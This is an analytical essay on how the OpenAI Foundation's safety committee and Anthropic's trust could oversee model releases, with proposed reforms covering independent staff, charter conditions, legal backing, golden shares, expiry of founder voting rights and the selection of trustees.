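The OpenAI Charter promises that if a like-minded rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and assist it instead. Keeping that promise would be the most demanding decision. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

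OpenAI's directors would first have to admit that a rival was ahead. They could dispute almost every word of the condition, including what counts as artificial general intelligence and whether the rival shares OpenAI's values. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, but it also overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue this year.

If the directors agreed that the condition was met, they would have to give up the growth OpenAI needs to pay for $750 billion in computing commitments. Investors would lose most of what they had paid for. Researchers might not want to work for the rival, the rival might not want them, and regulators would probably ask whether two leading competitors could lawfully agree to stop competing. Practical obstacles also ended OpenAI's brief merger talks with Anthropic in 2023.

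Even without legal force, the promise could help a director argue for cooperation, because OpenAI would have to explain why its published principle did not apply.

### Why blocking is easier than compelling

The Safety and Security Committee could carry out much of the promise to stop by refusing to approve new models, but it could not carry out the promise to assist, because that would require thousands of people to share their knowledge willingly and well.

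When a body blocks a release, employees only have to refrain from one act, and everyone would know if they released the model anyway. When a body orders a company to do something, such as spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, the executives can comply slowly, assign their weakest team or choose projects that also improve the product. The directors would need to check the work for years. Courts have a similar difficulty, since a judge can more easily forbid an act than supervise a research programme.

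This favours the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee can block a decision directly, whereas Anthropic's trustees must first compel a majority of directors to act. It also makes both bodies better suited to stopping a dangerous model than to making the next one safe. The six-month hold achieves its purpose only if the executives then build the safeguards they thought unnecessary.

### How an unused power can change what executives propose

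A veto can influence a company without anyone using it. Suppose executives who care only about speed expect a 30% chance that the committee will refuse a release, and a refusal would delay it by six months. Their expected delay is 1.8 months. If they spend one extra month on testing first, the chance of refusal falls to 5%, and their expected delay falls to 1.3 months, including the month of testing. They will choose the extra testing, the committee will approve the model, and the public will see a committee that has never refused a release.

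But if the executives think the committee is timid and put the chance of refusal at only 10%, they expect an average delay of 0.6 months from going ahead immediately, so they skip the extra testing. In this example, they do the testing only if they put the chance of refusal above about 22%. Their choice depends on what they believe about the committee's members, even though its legal power is the same in both cases.

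Trustees may also ask for less than they think is necessary because they expect founders and employees to overrule them. They might request a two-month delay when they think six months are needed, and the executives might agree at once. To an outsider, the company would look cooperative and the trust satisfied.

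## What would strengthen these bodies, and to whom should they answer?

The OpenAI Foundation most needs its own staff and more directors who don't also serve on the company's board. Anthropic's trust most needs specialists who work only for the trustees, and money the company can't withhold. These changes would cost little, but they wouldn't stop a rival from releasing a dangerous model. They would also give more power to people nobody elected, and critics disagree about who should be able to correct those people.

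### Separate boards and independent staff

Many of OpenAI's critics object that nearly the same people run the charity and the company. Judith Bell, a foundation executive, said the overlap "does not speak to independent decision-making" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

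The Foundation could fix most of this without replacing its board. If four of the nine shared directors left OpenAI Group's board, a majority of the Foundation's directors, six of eleven, would have no vote at the company. The company would lose four people who know its business, and the Foundation would have to recruit successors.

Not For Private Gain has asked for full-time staff and outside experts to support the Safety and Security Committee. It has also called for the Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive who understands AI safety as well as grantmaking. The Foundation had not appointed a chief executive by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyer. If the committee refused to allow a release and the executives disputed its authority, the Foundation's directors would need legal advice from someone who didn't also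 work for the company.

Hiring staff for the committee would do more than any other internal reform to get it information in time. A staff member would be responsible for reading the appendix where executives had put the testers' 1% estimate. If each specialist cost $1 million a year, a figure invented for illustration, twenty would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation says it will give away annually.

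Anthropic's trust has no such income, but Anthropic could give it an endowment. If the trustees invested $500 million outside the AI industry and earned 4% a year, they could hire the same twenty people. A $500 million endowment is less than 1% of what the company's Public Benefit Fund was worth at the offering price.

### Weaker financial ties to the company

OpenAI describes the Foundation's shares as "aligning long-term incentives around impact and growth". That is an odd goal for a body that may have to sacrifice growth. If the Foundation sold half of its ordinary shares and invested the money elsewhere, it would lose half as much on its ordinary shares whenever OpenAI's share price fell.

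Selling shares would also have drawbacks for the Foundation, which would miss any later gains on them and have fewer votes to protect a director. If its stake in the company fell from 26% to 13%, about 77% of the other shareholders' votes would be enough to remove a director against its wishes, compared with 90% now.

Diversifying might also improve the Foundation's grants. Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation could avoid funding research that finds faults in OpenAI's models, because the findings would hurt the company commercially. Even if the Foundation sold shares, its warrant would still reward fast growth. OpenAI could exchange the warrant for a fixed number of shares, but outsiders can't judge what number would be fair until the company publishes the warrant's terms.

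To avoid another move like Cuéllar's from trustee to executive, Anthropic could adopt a policy of not hiring trustees for two years after they leave the trust. A similar US rule bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm in the past year. Anthropic's policy would deter some candidates, especially younger ones, in a field with few independent experts, but two years seems a reasonable compromise between no limit and a lifetime ban.

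### Published agreements and conditions in the charter

Aprill also told Stokel-Walker that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed because the law requires them to publish so little. Anthropic published its trust agreement when it filed to go public. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the resolution and the contract that define the safety committee's powers. Going public may not force OpenAI to release them, since Bracy and Orson Aguilar report that the Securities and Exchange Commission has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations.

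Publishing the documents that set out a body's powers mainly protects it against having those powers quietly rewritten, because outsiders can object only to changes they can recognise. Publication also shows opponents where the body is weak, but the executives and large investors best placed to overrule it have probably read the documents already.

Writing safety conditions into the charter would do more. A release condition outside the charter would have no more legal force than OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival. A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, but a charter amendment generally needs the votes of both directors and stockholders. With all four of the trust's seats filled, Anthropic's founders would need the support of at least one trust-elected director to repeal a charter condition.

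The charter would be difficult to word. If it banned any release with more than a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, executives who wanted to release the model would press the testers to write 0.3%. A required procedure is harder to evade. For example, the charter could require an outside evaluator to report to the committee or the trustees at least 30 days before the release of any model above a certain capability. This rule would sometimes delay harmless models, and a definition of capability written in 2026 might miss the dangerous models of 2030.

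### Why some writers want the law behind these bodies

All of these reforms depend on companies choosing to adopt them. Fried and Reiter advise regulators not to count on that, and the later choices of two former OpenAI leaders support their advice. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both saw OpenAI's 2023 crisis from inside, but neither gave a mission body power over investors at the company they started afterwards, according to Gioino.

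Other scholars doubt that internal bodies can resist commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter cite *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which concludes that a slide towards profit may be inevitable. They also quote Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because such directors usually lack shareholders' support or money of their own. This criticism applies less to the OpenAI Foundation, which has a large shareholding and a formal veto over releases, than to Anthropic's trust.

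Outside backing could take several forms, which would help in different ways if a company wanted to release the dangerous model.

| Form of backing | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general monitoring | Take directors to court if they put money before the mission | Depends on one elected official, who may learn of the release too late |
| Independent audits | Test the executives' 0.1% against the testers' 1% | An auditor can report a danger but not stop a release |
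| A legal duty to halt | Make every developer in the jurisdiction wait | Legislators must define the danger in advance |
| A special share for a public body | Refuse the release within days | The body may use its veto for other purposes |

Attorneys general could use their existing powers to monitor OpenAI more closely. Not For Private Gain recommends that they require records, written at the time of each important decision, showing that the safety committee considered only the mission. Such records would make it much harder to invent a respectable reason later. But the attorneys general must also want to enforce the agreement. Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to change it.

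OpenAI itself has supported some legal requirements. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that after the Hugging Face attack, the company asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to add shutdown controls and independent audits to the state's AI safety law. The report card objects that OpenAI's own reforms are still voluntary. The request may be sincere even so, since a company may prefer a rule that also binds its rivals. The trustees or the committee should choose the auditor, because an auditor who depends on the executives to keep the contract has a reason to please them.

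A legal duty to halt unsafe releases would help an internal body most. California's law requires OpenAI to write safety rules and penalises it for breaking them, which rewards a company for promising little. If the law itself set the standard, directors who halted a release could tell investors that it was illegal, and the company would lose fewer customers during the delay because competitors would have to wait too. Regulators would still rely on information from inside the company, so the committee and the trustees would remain useful even under a strict law.

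### The risk of political capture

Giving a public body a special share is the fastest of the four remedies and the easiest to abuse. Governments have long kept "golden shares" in companies they privatised, which let them veto certain decisions without owning much of the business. In 2025 the US government took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and the president can use it to block plant closures.

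A public body could hold a share in an AI developer that gave it only the right to delay a release. But an official who can hold up a release worth $20 billion can ask for a great deal in return for approving it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons suggests what an official might ask for. If the Pentagon had held a veto over Claude's next release in early 2026, Anthropic would have found it much harder to keep those bans.

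Lawmakers could limit the damage by giving the share to an independent agency, capping each delay at six months and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. The share should carry no power to order a release or to grant the government access. The six-month cap would make the veto less useful against a longer-lasting danger, and a determined president could still appoint loyal people to the agency. A general duty to halt seems safer, because a court can check whether officials applied it equally to every company.

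### The case against unelected guardians

A body that can defy investors is also free from their discipline. Fried and Reiter call the people who run such a body "agents without principals". Investors can usually replace an ordinary director, and they can pay one in shares so that the director gains when they do. Neither method makes a trustee serve humanity. Nobody can write a bonus for benefiting society, because people don't agree on how to measure the benefit.

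That leaves the trustees' own judgement. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for this job is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Letting them choose their successors repeats the gamble without any outside check. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's current directors will probably do nothing wild, but that a structure meant to last for decades has to work with less congenial successors.

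Fried expected Anthropic's trustees to back off from any plan that investors strongly disliked, because investors could remove the trustees' powers. But this pressure would work as well against a necessary plan as against a foolish one. Since the listing, the founders and employees have probably been best able to apply it, and they may be no more impartial than the investors were.

### Expiry dates for founder control

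Founders' special voting rights raise the same objection. Open MIC's *Investor Brief* (2026) warned against letting a few "founder kings" govern AI without answering to investors or the public. It urged investors to act before OpenAI and Anthropic went public, while they still had the most leverage. That leverage was not enough at Anthropic, whose offering went ahead although SOC Investment Group had asked Morgan Stanley, an underwriter, to postpone it.

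Unequal voting structures like this are now common, appearing in about a quarter to a third of recent US listings (Sharon Hannes and Adi Libson, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). *Voting on Voting Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) summarises research showing that any financial advantage of these structures tends to fade quickly. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, generally opposes directors at such companies (Bell, Ben-Tzur and Gartland, *ISS Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Changes*, 2026). Investors who follow that advice can't unseat any of Anthropic's directors while the founders and the trust together elect the whole board.

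Institutional investors therefore want expiry dates on unequal voting rights. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Letter to Delaware State Bar Association* (2019) proposed a state law ending these rights seven years after a listing unless shareholders extended them. Delaware did not adopt it. The council's *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a June letter to SpaceX, repeated the seven-year limit but called for each class of shares to vote separately on an extension. Under that rule, Anthropic's Class F share would last until November 2033, by which time the company may have made its most dangerous decisions, and would then expire unless ordinary shareholders agreed to keep it.

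The council's principle would also threaten the trust. In the same letter, it objects to a class of SpaceX shares that elects 51% of the directors for as long as a single share exists. Anthropic's Class T share elects four of seven directors and also has no expiry date. Elon Musk controls the SpaceX shares and profits from the company, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but a rule that every vote must match an economic stake would apply to both. An expiry date makes more sense for Class F than for Class T, because if investors could vote the trust out in 2033, the trustees would have to keep them happy until then.

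Ending the founders' control might even make Anthropic a little more cautious. Pension funds often own a small part of almost every listed company. Suppose $1 trillion of the catastrophe's $5 trillion damage would fall on other listed companies. At a 1% risk, release still leaves the developer's shareholders $5 billion ahead but costs the other companies an expected $10 billion, so a fund that owns the same fraction of all of them would rather wait. It would support release only if the risk were below 0.8%, while someone with shares only in the developer would accept about 1.3%. The public's limit is 0.4%.

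### Who speaks for people without shares?

Even a cautious pension fund represents only a small part of the public. The council's public pension funds have more than 15 million participants, fewer than one in 500 of the world's population. Its letter describes a duty to protect their retirement savings, but they could lose more than their savings in a catastrophe. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) points out that people who own no AI shares would also suffer in a financial downturn. So replacing the trustees with shareholders would not give the public a vote.

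The trustees' independence doesn't mean they represent the public. Anthropic says it lets them "balance the interests of the public alongside the interests of Anthropic's stockholders". Owning no shares removes one bias, but it doesn't help a trustee know what a call-centre worker in Manila wants. This matters little when the danger is an engineered disease, which almost everyone wants to avoid, but much more when a model would lower prices for some people and eliminate jobs for others. The trustees therefore have a stronger claim to block catastrophes than to decide how the company should share out AI's benefits.

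Central bankers also make unpopular decisions without standing for election, but elected politicians appoint them. The president nominated Ben Bernanke as chair of the Federal Reserve and the Senate confirmed him, whereas no elected official had a say when he joined Anthropic's trust.

Outside institutions could choose the trustees instead. A national academy of sciences, a public health body, a trade union federation and universities on other continents might each choose one. The founders could no longer hope for like-minded trustees, and trustees could not drop a colleague for being difficult. But someone would have to select the institutions, and many of them may soon depend on AI money. A university that has applied for part of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion a year might hesitate to nominate one of OpenAI's critics.

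Choosing trustees by lot would avoid that problem, but five people are too few to represent the public reliably. If 60% of the public would hold back a model and 40% would release it, a random group of five would have a majority for release about 32% of the time. With 99 people, as in several of Ireland's citizens' assemblies, the chance falls to about 2%. An assembly that large could not study secret test results in the three weeks before a release, but it could question the trustees once a year and decide whether each should stay. The trustees would then have someone to answer to other than investors, founders or politicians.

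Several institutions could also each nominate qualified candidates, with the trustee then chosen from among them by lot, which would stop both the company and the existing trustees from picking a favourite. Anthropic's trustees could try the nomination step without changing the trust agreement, because they choose their own successors. They had an empty seat in October 2026 and could ask outside institutions to nominate people for it.
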